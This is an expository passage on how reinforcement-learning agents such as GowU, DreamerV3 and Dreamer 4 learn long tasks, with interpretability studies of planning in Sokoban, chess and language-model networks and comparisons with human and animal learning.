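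The finished policies scored 196,312 on average, twice as much as the routes they had learned from, and the best run reached 263,111. Part of the reason is that some of them learned to wait, which is patience in the ordinary sense of the word, without anyone having demonstrated it to them. They went back and forth between the first room and the one beside it until the first key reappeared, instead of travelling to distant rooms for keys.

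The table compares scores in Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, except that the human tester played the ordinary game.

| Player | Score | Main help |
|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 4,753 | – |
| RND | 8,152 | Bonus for unfamiliar images |
| MEME, successor to Agent57 | 9,429 | Novelty bonus |
| Salimans and Chen's agent | 10,000 | One human recording, saved positions |
| Go-Explore with simple cells | 43,791 | Hand-designed cells, saved positions, no sticky actions during the search |
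| GowU | 196,312 | Saved positions, novelty measure |

Training the policy took 15 to 20 billion frames, or roughly eight to ten years of play. Finding the rewards thus took much less play than learning to collect them reliably, the reverse of what the game's reputation suggests. In Pitfall!, GowU scored 101,972, compared with 6,945 for Go-Explore. It also trained a simulated robot hand to open a door, hammer a nail and move a ball, with success rates of at least 95%. For these tasks, however, the search received an extra point when the hand first touched the right object.

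GowU also has some prior structure. It must be able to restore the game to an earlier position, which is easy in a simulator but usually impractical with a physical robot. It also needs a definition of failure. Because the search always selects the particle with the most points, it can favor quick rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, it found a previously unknown bug that let the player trade a key for points without opening a door, wait for the key to reappear, and repeat this indefinitely. Mhammedi and Cohan had to write a detector that marked any particle using the trick as dead. The same preference could be a serious weakness in a game where taking an early point ruled out a larger reward later, as in the robot's corridor.

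### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a harder test of whether an agent has learned a general skill, because every attempt can take place in a new, randomly generated world where a memorised route is useless. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone to make a stone pickaxe, find and smelt iron to make an iron one, and then search deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes.

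*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first agent to do this from scratch, without human examples or a hand-made series of lessons. It consists of three networks that learn at the same time: a world model, an actor and a critic. The world model compresses what the agent sees into an internal state and predicts the next state and reward after each action. The actor, which is the policy, learns from imagined play. Starting from situations the agent has met in the real game, the actor and the world model generate sequences of 15 steps, less than a second of Minecraft. The critic, a value function, estimates the rewards that would come after those steps, and training makes the actor more likely to choose actions that led to a high total reward. In the real game, the actor chooses its actions without looking ahead.

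Hafner and colleagues trained ten DreamerV3 agents from scratch for 100 million steps each. At 20 steps a second, that is 58 days of play, although their paper gives about 100 days. All ten agents found at least one diamond, while three other standard methods found none. But even at the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of attempts.

The agent also earned rewards along the way, with one point for each of 12 milestones: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and the diamond. People had therefore already divided the task into ordered steps. The agent still had to discover how to complete each step, including how many logs or iron ingots the next one needed. Hafner and colleagues also made it easier to break blocks and let the agent craft an item with a single action.

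DreamerV3 could learn from the screen image as well as from those 12 points. When the researchers stopped the world model from learning to reconstruct the image, performance on a set of 14 tasks fell much further than when they stopped it from learning from rewards. This supports the idea that a learner can get past the one-bit limit by using everything it observes. But a world model doesn't solve the problem of finding rewards. DreamerV3 scored 1,852 in Montezuma's Revenge, well below the human tester.

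Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, took nearly the opposite approach with Dreamer 4, which learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without interacting with the game during training. It first learned to predict the recordings, then learned to imitate the players, and finally practised by reinforcement learning inside its world model.

| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
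|---|---|---|
| Experience | 100 million steps of its own play | 2,541 hours of human play |
| Practice in the real game | Yes | None |
| Length of an attempt in the test | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Crafting | Single actions | Mouse and keyboard |
| Guidance | 12 milestone rewards | Rewards for 20 tasks, prompts during play |
| Attempts that yielded a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The two success rates are not directly comparable, because Dreamer 4 had more time in each attempt but more difficult controls. Its results at earlier milestones are more informative. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of attempts and an iron one in 29%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on text and images, learned from the same recordings by imitation alone and made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in imagination helped most with the later milestones, where small mistakes have had more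 time to add up. Dreamer 4 therefore learned the sequence of steps from human examples, and reinforcement learning made it better at carrying them out.

### How far ahead the rewards counted

OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, is the clearest case of researchers increasing an agent's patience during training. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and each side tries to destroy the other's base. The half-life formula makes it possible to compare OpenAI's two discount factors with those used in other games.

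| System | γ | Half-life in steps | Steps per second | Half-life in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, initial setting | 0.998 | 346 | 7.5 | 46 seconds |
| OpenAI Five, later setting | 0.9997 | 2,310 | 7.5 | 5 minutes |
| GowU's policies in Montezuma's Revenge | 0.999 | 693 | 15 | 46 seconds |
| DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 in Minecraft | 0.997 | 231 | 20 | 12 seconds |

Even in OpenAI Five's later setting, the half-life is short compared with a match. At the start of a 45-minute game, victory is almost nine half-lives away, so it has about 0.2% of its full weight. OpenAI compensated with rewards for intermediate successes, such as gaining gold and destroying towers. OpenAI Five beat the world champions in 2019, so an agent can win a long game even if it gives the final result little weight at the start.

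The gap is far larger in Minecraft. A diamond 20 minutes away is 104 half-lives in the future for DreamerV3, so it carries practically no weight. The agent chops down its first tree because a log earns a point and planks will soon earn another, and the diamond has no influence. By the time the diamond is close enough to matter, the agent already has an iron pickaxe. Its success therefore shows that it can learn a long chain of short tasks, each with its own reward, but hardly tests whether it can work towards a distant goal.

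Raising the discount factor alone would not fix this, because the agent would still have to find the diamond and propagate its value back over some 24,000 steps. In these experiments, people mostly tuned how much late rewards counted and built ways to reach them, using milestones, saved positions or recordings. The agents learned the many skills in between. GowU's policies learned to wait for the key even with a discount half-life of only 46 seconds, so an agent can learn patience if the reward is near enough or practice begins close to it.

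The researchers also helped their agents keep track of where they were in a task. GowU's policies in Montezuma's Revenge received the last four frames and also the frame in which they had last earned a reward, because the same room can call for different actions at different stages. DreamerV3 had its own memory but also received a list of the items it had obtained. Dreamer 4 could see only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and the researchers wrote a sequence of prompts specifying which item it should pursue next.

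## Evidence of plans inside trained networks

To find out whether an agent worked out a route in advance or learned the right response to each situation, researchers examine its network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. They have found plans in a puzzle-solving agent, a chess network and language models. The evidence is strongest for the puzzle-solving agent and weakest for the language models.

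### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model trained to predict something from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher suspects that 32 activations in the corridor robot's network encode whether it will turn left later. The researcher runs the robot many times, records the activations at each moment and what the robot did afterwards, and fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high before a left turn and low otherwise. If the weighted sum also predicts left turns on new runs, the activations contain information about whether the robot will turn left.

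A probe can appear to find a plan in a network that has none, because the probe itself may compute the plan from what the network has stored about the present situation. To guard against this, researchers keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the raw input or on a network with random weights.

Even a probe that passes these checks does not prove that the network uses the information, because a network may store information that no later part of it reads. A probe can also predict later outputs when the network does no planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave the example of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, whose output a probe could predict many steps ahead.

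Interventions test whether a network uses a pattern found in its activations. The researcher changes some activations while the network is running and checks whether its behaviour changes as expected. Steering adds a pattern, such as the one a probe associates with turning left. Ablation sets activations to zero, and activation patching replaces them with activations recorded while the network was processing a different input. If adding the pattern for "left" makes the robot turn left at the correct point in the corridor, the network uses that pattern.

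### A Sokoban agent with no planner

The puzzle-solver is DRC, the model-free agent that Guez and colleagues tested on Sokoban. Each level has four boxes and four targets in an area of 8×8 squares, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

DRC's network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its memory from one move to the next. The memory is a grid with a set of numbers for each square of the board.

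After a billion steps of practice, DRC solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. An agent with a built-in way to simulate future moves solved 84%. When DRC was trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with seven, its performance fell by only 3.5%. Guez and colleagues also gave it up to ten extra steps of computation before its first move, which improved its results on harder levels by about 5%. A simpler network without the grid did not benefit from the extra steps.

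Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent for 250 million steps and examined its internal workings to check whether these results came from rules of thumb alone.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan as facts about individual squares. They trained probes for two such facts:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does
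- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

Both facts are about the future, so the researchers could label each square only after the agent had finished the level. A probe given only the 32 activations that one layer held for a square did far better than a probe given the same square of the board. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations to the first probe hardly helped, so the network kept its information about each square at the matching place in its memory.

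The researchers then drew the predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes appeared gradually, extending forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the arrows first followed an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one. In another, the route from a box switched to a different target. When the agent had to wait five steps at the start, the arrows matched its later moves increasingly closely.

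This resembles bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem. If a puzzle offers four choices at each step and its solution is ten steps long, a search from the start may have to examine 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million. Two five-step searches that meet in the middle examine only 2 × 4⁵ = 2,048. The tree search that programmers built into AlphaZero works only forwards, so DRC seems to have learned a different procedure from the one its designers might have given it.

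To test whether the arrows guided the agent, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels with a short and a long walking route to the boxes. The agent normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. The agent then took the long route and solved the level in 90–99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed. In another 200 levels, they tried to make it push a box along a longer route, which worked in 56–81% of cases. Random patterns of similar strength worked about 30% of the time in the first set and 4–32% in the second. In the examples they examined, the arrows changed to follow the new route, so the agent appeared to have changed its plan as well as its next step.

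They also checked copies of the network saved during training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well, which links the plans to the behaviour that Guez and colleagues had observed.

### Plans 50 steps ahead

These interventions used simple, handmade levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test in 24,000 situations on difficult standard levels. Its probe correctly predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Half of the ordinary levels take 30 steps or fewer, so a 50-step plan can cover a whole level.

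They also compared how well each probe predicted the future with how often interventions based on it changed the agent's behaviour as intended. The prediction score below is out of 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
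| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The third row shows why a probe alone is not enough. A probe can predict fairly well from the network's activations which box comes next, but changing that information barely affected what the agent did. The plan that guides the agent is mainly about where the boxes will go.

Many of the failed interventions on box movements would have left a box stuck against a wall, and the agent tended to ignore such changes. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%. If they stopped intervening partway through a bad plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it.

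### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. Each step loses the agent 0.1 points, but finishing a level earns 10, so a short delay is worthwhile if it prevents a push that would make the level unsolvable.

Several tests indicated that the agent was using the time it spent circling to plan. Most of the circles began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan was least complete. On difficult levels, the plan was worse than usual at the start of a circle and then improved about 60% faster per step than at comparable moments. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equal period of waiting, the agent then made the same moves as it had after circling for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of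 levels. They also trained versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these versions did much less pacing and stood still instead.

Pacing helps to explain why extra thinking time improves DRC's results. In levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it ran without that time. It had learned to delay in many such situations, but not all.

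This is also a simple form of patience. Nobody told the agent to stop and think or rewarded it for doing so, but it learned to accept a small immediate loss for a better chance of a later reward.

### Whether the Sokoban agent searches

The two research teams agree that DRC forms plans and acts on them, but they describe the process differently. Bush and colleagues interpreted the changing arrows as a search that evaluates possible routes. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network held several complete plans at once, gave each a value and chose the best, but they found none. They also found that extra thinking time did not help more on levels that required more work from a standard search algorithm. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this way and may instead keep improving one plan with rules of thumb.

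The interventions are good evidence that DRC forms plans and acts on them. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires an agent to evaluate its plans, and the evidence for that is weaker. It consists mainly of examples in which DRC replaced a bad route with a better one, which a network could do by making local corrections, without comparing the route with a complete alternative.

The procedure carries over to some levels outside the training set. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the part of the network that fixed the board size, then tested the network on human-designed levels. Without further training, it solved 64 of the 484 levels that were larger than the training boards in both dimensions. But on a series of simple zigzag corridors, it solved every level up to 15×15 and none from 16×16 upwards, however long it could compute. A conventional search program would solve the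 longer corridors easily. DRC's procedure therefore generalises beyond a list of memorised positions, but not as far as a search algorithm does.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

DRC is small, with about 1.3 million adjustable numbers, and researchers chose Sokoban because it requires planning. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a Leela Chess Zero network that its developers had built simply to play good chess. It has 109 million adjustable numbers and normally works with a tree search. Jenner and Kapur's team switched the search off, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass through its 15 layers.

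The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not, since these were the most likely to require looking ahead. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4 on the third move, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

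The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. They took the replacements from a slightly altered position in which the original solution no longer worked. On average, patching the square where the piece would land on the third move was enough to reduce a 50% chance of the right first move to about 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, the next most influential square would have reduced it only to about 37%.

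Jenner and colleagues then looked for the route that the information takes. In this type of network, components called attention heads carry information from one square to another. One head often carried it from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. In over a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this link alone would reduce a 50% chance of the right move to 18% or less. Other heads carried information along the moves that a particular type of piece can make. For example, stopping the rook heads from carrying information away from h4 should prevent the network from detecting that a rook there gives checkmate. Interventions of this kind had a similarly large effect in 60% of the puzzles the researchers tested.

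A probe could also predict the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. This is good evidence of look-ahead, but only in difficult positions and along one line of play. The network had learned from the results of an earlier version's tree search. DRC's training included no search, so it is better evidence that look-ahead can develop without search.

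*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to later moves and found evidence of look-ahead to the fifth move and weaker evidence to the seventh (the player's own fourth). The head that carried information back from the third move did the same for later ones, so the network seems to use one mechanism at several distances. Cruz also tested positions with two roughly equal solutions. Disturbing the third-move square of one solution often raised the network's chance of choosing the other, which suggests that it considers more than one line.

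But the effects depended heavily on the pattern of squares involved and on whether the line ended in checkmate. Cruz acknowledged that the tests could not distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Solutions that the network discards

Look-ahead inside a network does not guarantee that the network will act on it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same chess network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. Using selection rules similar to Jenner and colleagues', they found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

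The look-ahead worked much as usual in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and cutting the link between the third and first moves still had a large effect. In 97% of cases, the network's separate estimate of its winning chances was higher for the right move than for the one it played.

The right move involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and the network usually chose a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it failed some that it had solved before.

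The search that provides the network's training targets put an average of 93% of its weight on the right move in these positions, so the training objective did not cause the network's mistakes. The preference for safety probably helps in ordinary games but hurts in these rarer positions.

This makes it harder to judge a system's abilities from its results. A system can look ahead correctly and still choose badly, so a wrong answer does not prove that it failed to look ahead.

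### Rhymes in language models

A language model produces one token at a time, but it may prepare for a word well before writing it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for such preparation in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which the model had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". One of its answers was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

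The Anthropic researchers found activations for "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When they suppressed these activations, the model often ended with "habit" instead, and the words before it changed to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also insert an unrelated word, such as "green", and make the model end the line with it. Maar and colleagues pointed out that the evidence came from a few persuasive examples in one model, and that outsiders could not repeat the experiment because the model was closed.

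Hanna and Ameisen tested open models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They counted an internal representation of a word as a plan only if it caused the model to write that word later and also shaped the words leading up to it. Their simplest test asked the model to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that has already planned "accountant" should write "an", while a model with no plan will probably write "a", which is more common.

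Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" reliably. It had activations for "accountant" before it wrote the article, and setting them to zero made "an" less likely. The 4-billion and 8-billion models often failed, but strengthening the same kind of activations greatly improved their answers. They seemed to have a rudimentary form of the mechanism but not to use it consistently.

Couplets were harder, though the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time. They usually began the second line with little preparation for the rhyme, and only near its end did they use the sound from the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen intervened to change that sound, the larger models often switched to the new rhyme, but the rest of the line fit it no better than the original line did. A few examples showed preparation for short phrases, such as "in the night".

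Hanna and Ameisen concluded that this type of planning increases with model size but seldom reaches far ahead, and that models learn it task by task. They suggested that one reason is how language models learn. During basic training, a model always sees the correct text so far, even if it would have written something else. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway and the model can go on to predict "accountant", so it never has to deal with the results of its own poor preparation. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might create more pressure to plan. DRC had that pressure because a careless push could make a level impossible to finish, and DRC would then miss the reward for finishing it.

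### Information stored and information used

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, a probe at the line break between two rhyming lines predicted the coming rhyme much better than one at the next word. A researcher using only probes might have concluded that all these models were planning.

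Ma and Rui got a different result from patching, in which they replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem whose first line ended in a different sound. If a model relied on a plan stored there, its second line should have switched to the new sound. Gemma-3-27B switched 67% of the time, and no other model switched more than 7%. Most of the others switched rhymes only when the researchers patched the last word of the first line. They apparently referred back to that word and did not use the information at the line break.

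In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carried nearly all the rhyme information to the line break. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of poems for these tests, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between this model and the rest is very large.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion, finding signs of planning in all 23 models they tested, which had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The signs were weaker in small models. They steered each model towards a new rhyme, then deleted the first line and the final word and had the model fill in the last word again. It produced the intended rhyme about as often as it did for lines written without steering, so the earlier words in the line must have been leading up to that rhyme. In a separate test with questions, steering a model towards a different answer also changed whether it used "a" or "an".

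The researchers disagree partly about what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but this may only change the word that the model later uses to find a rhyme. At the line break, steering worked well only for Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. The teams also disagree about whether the rest of the line suits the new rhyme. This is harder to explain, though they used different methods to change the activations and to judge the result. Maar and colleagues also found that rhyming and answering questions relied on different parts of the network, which supports Hanna and Ameisen's view that models learn to plan task by task.

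The rhyme studies concern only what a language model plans without writing the plan down. A model that writes out its reasoning can list steps, check them and refer back to them, so it doesn't need to hold the whole plan in its activations. None of these results limits how far ahead a model can plan in writing.

### Planning or a collection of tricks

A sceptic can accept every experiment here and still argue that the networks haven't learned to plan in any general sense, and that each has only learned tricks that work on the problems it trained on. The language models' preparation mostly covers a few words and depends on the task. The chess network's look-ahead is strongest in certain patterns and fades after a few moves. DRC's plans fit a memory laid out like the board.

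The sceptic's description is largely accurate so far for the language models. It fits the chess network less well, because one mechanism handles moves at several distances and the network appears to weigh alternatives. It fits DRC least well. In levels it has never seen, DRC builds a long sequence of moves, revises it, delays acting until it is ready, and follows a different sequence when researchers change its activations. Even if this is a trick, it achieves most of what people want from planning, at least in Sokoban.

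The studies therefore show that planning does not always have to be built in. Ordinary reinforcement learning, starting from random weights and without human examples or a search procedure, produced a network that forms plans and acts on them. It did so in a small world with fixed rules, where the agent could see everything and practise for hundreds of millions of steps. Bush and colleagues also found some evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a network of a more common design, but said it was still unknown whether a generic agent could learn to plan in a generic environment.

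Inspecting networks this way cannot easily answer that question, because a researcher has to guess what a plan will look like before training a probe to find it. In Sokoban and chess, the squares of the board make the guess easier, but nobody knows in advance what to look for in a network that is planning a business or a scientific project. If the probes find nothing, the network may have no plan, or it may store one in an unexpected form.

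The tests also cover only the kind of problem a network was trained for, so they do not show whether the same mechanism would work under new rules. Cruz suggested examining a chess network in a version of the game with slightly different rules. If its look-ahead followed the new rules after little or no extra training, that would be much better evidence of a general procedure than another successful probe in ordinary chess.

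## Comparisons with people and animals

People often adapt within minutes when a familiar game's look or rules change. They also draw on earlier experience, so comparing them with a machine that starts from random weights requires separating how fast each learns from how much each already knows.

### A game in disguise

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) took away the clues that people rely on. They built a browser game in the style of Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and takes it to a door. The only reward came at the door. They then redrew the game in several ways without changing its structure or shortest route. Each version had 120 new players, who were told only to finish quickly using the arrow keys.

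| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangers drawn as treats, useful things drawn as dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space disguised, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
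| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual clues about objects removed | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did, so people had been using the picture of the key to work out what to do. But two more general ideas mattered even more: that anything that stands out is worth a visit, and that things that look alike behave alike. Without any visual clues, people explored almost at random. Many gave up, even after the researchers more than doubled the pay, so that version was probably harder than the average time of 20 minutes suggests. Reversing the arrow keys, or turning the picture on its side so that things fell sideways, raised the time to only about three minutes.

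The full game was too hard for the learning agents of 2018, so Dubey and colleagues tested an agent with a curiosity bonus on a smaller game. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions and a redrawn version in about 6,500, while the agent needed about four million for each. People's advantage fell from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold entirely because they got slower. In further versions, the agent's speed hardly changed when the researchers disguised what the objects were, where they were, or which surfaces could support the player. But the agent took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar. Dubey and colleagues attributed this to its convolutional layers, which have a built-in assumption about visual similarity.

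Prior knowledge thus explains a good part of people's speed, though the experiment can't show how much, because even in the hardest version players knew that games have goals and that things fall. The players were also adults, so the results don't show that any of this knowledge is innate. Dubey and colleagues pointed out, however, that infants seem to acquire such knowledge roughly in order of its usefulness in the game, starting with the most useful. Babies have some notion of an object by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise particular objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months.

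The same knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal, and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found rewards hidden in the empty space and collected almost four times as much reward as the people did.

### Two hours of Atari

The Atari games allow a longer-running comparison of learning speed. Researchers have usually trained DQN and its successors on 200 million frames per game, or almost 39 days of continuous play. They compare the results with scores from people who had two hours of play, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Atari 100k benchmark gives machines a similar allowance of 100,000 steps, which *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) puts at 1.85 hours. That is one five-hundredth of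 the usual training time.

Machines now come close to the human reference scores within this limit. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) reported in November that MeanQ-BBF scored 0.96 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1. The figure is the average of the middle half of all results across 26 games. BBF (Bigger, Better, Faster), the 2023 system that MeanQ-BBF builds on, scored 0.84 in the same tests. Both systems are model-free and start from random weights, without human examples, the rules of the games or built-in search.

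Most of the improvement over DQN came from learning more from each moment of play. DQN adjusts its network once every four steps. In these tests, BBF adjusted a much larger network twice every step, which is eight times as often. Training this often on so little experience could make the network fit its early games too closely, so BBF periodically resets some of its layers. It also learns to predict its own internal representation of what comes next, so it can learn even when there is no reward. MeanQ-BBF trains five of these networks and averages their value estimates so that some of their errors cancel out.

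The five networks together took about eight times as much processor time as one. Feigenbaum and colleagues also tried making one BBF network about five times larger, but its score fell to 0.72. More computation could replace experience only after people had found a suitable way to use it. Planning is another way to learn more from limited experience. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* named EfficientZero V2, which runs a tree search at every step, as the best system on this benchmark in mid-2025.

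"Human level" is a loose term here. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the reference scores, which are fixed numbers from earlier tests. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is only 30.5, so an agent that scores 60 counts as twice human level. A few games like this can raise the average sharply. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 156.6% of the human score but a median of only 71.3%, so its agent was below the human reference in at least half the games. The 26 games also exclude those that need advanced exploration or memory, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Two hours of practice is also far from the limit of human skill. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* notes that no agent, however long its training, had averaged even 80% of the human world records.

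Still, machines once needed several hundred times as much practice as people on these 26 games, and that gap has nearly closed. The machine might even be ahead by Chollet's definition of intelligence, which counts both prior knowledge and experience against a learner, because it begins each game with no concept of an object.

### Easier games, lower scores

A high score after two hours or 39 days does not show what an agent has learned. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested what agents had learned by making familiar games easier. They altered the console's memory while a game was running, which let them change one feature at a time. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and coconuts that kill the player.

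Their clearest example is Pong, a simple form of table tennis. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the paddle's position. This works well throughout training. When the researchers kept the paddle still while the ball approached the agent, agents that relied on the paddle played much worse, although the ball was as visible as before.

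About 130 people were each tested on one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the games, slightly lower in Bank Heist, and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze. The agents had trained for 200 million frames, but even IMPALA, the standard agent that held up best, lost more than half its score on the altered version in 10 of the 15 games.

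Some agents received a description of the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. Changes of colour hardly affected them, and the best of them lost less than 30% in nine games. But most changes to how a game played still caused large losses. This partly supports Marcus, since a built-in notion of objects helped but was not enough by itself.

The experiment probably exaggerates the usual difference between people and agents. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 alterations partly because most agents did badly on them. On a wider set of alterations, IMPALA's average stayed above the human reference. People could also keep learning while they played the altered game, whereas the agents' networks no longer changed.

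The results of Blüml and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that reward alone is not enough to build agents that truly understand. An agent that has seen only one version of Pong has no reason to learn that the paddle and the ball can move separately, because it gets the same reward whether it watches the paddle or the ball. People have seen thousands of moving things outside the game. Training an agent on many versions of the game might remove this weakness, and the hypothesis that reward is enough was always about rich environments.

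### What animals inherit

People may acquire their useful assumptions in childhood or be born with some of them. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argued that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours and a spider is born ready to hunt, which leaves little time for learning. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own.

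Zador also calculated how much the genome could specify. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which makes 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, so at least 10¹⁴ connections. To say which neuron a connection leads to takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits. A complete wiring diagram would therefore need

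10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

A wiring diagram of the human brain would take up about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, even if the genome encoded nothing else. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its diagram, measured the same way, takes up only about 7 kilobytes. Its wiring is also largely the same from one worm to the next.

The human genome must contain rules for growing a brain. Rat pups show how such rules can combine with learning. When they first leave the nest, their brains immediately begin to map their surroundings, using cells that respond to particular places. The pups are born with the tendency to make maps but learn what each map contains.

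The human genome holds about a gigabyte of information, which is too little to contain an adult's knowledge, so people must learn most of what they know. But a short rule can produce complicated behaviour, so the genome's small size does not show that little is innate. Evidence on how much is innate has to come from animals whose experience researchers control completely.

### Chicks and networks in the same room

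Newborn chicks suit such experiments because they can walk on their first day and need no parents. Justin Wood's laboratory raises them in chambers where screens provide nearly everything they see. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that a chick that has seen a single object from a limited range of angles can recognise it from new angles. Machine-learning systems typically need thousands to millions of labelled images to learn to recognise objects. At first glance, this contrast looks like strong evidence for innate knowledge.

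The laboratory then gave networks the same experience. For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), the researchers built a virtual copy of the chamber, moved a simulated chick around it, and trained transformers on what the simulated chick saw. The transformers had no labels and learned by treating images close together in time as views of the same thing. They solved the same recognition tasks as the chicks. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) reports a similar result for convolutional networks. At least for this skill, much of the chick's apparent advantage came from seeing one object continuously instead of many unrelated photographs.

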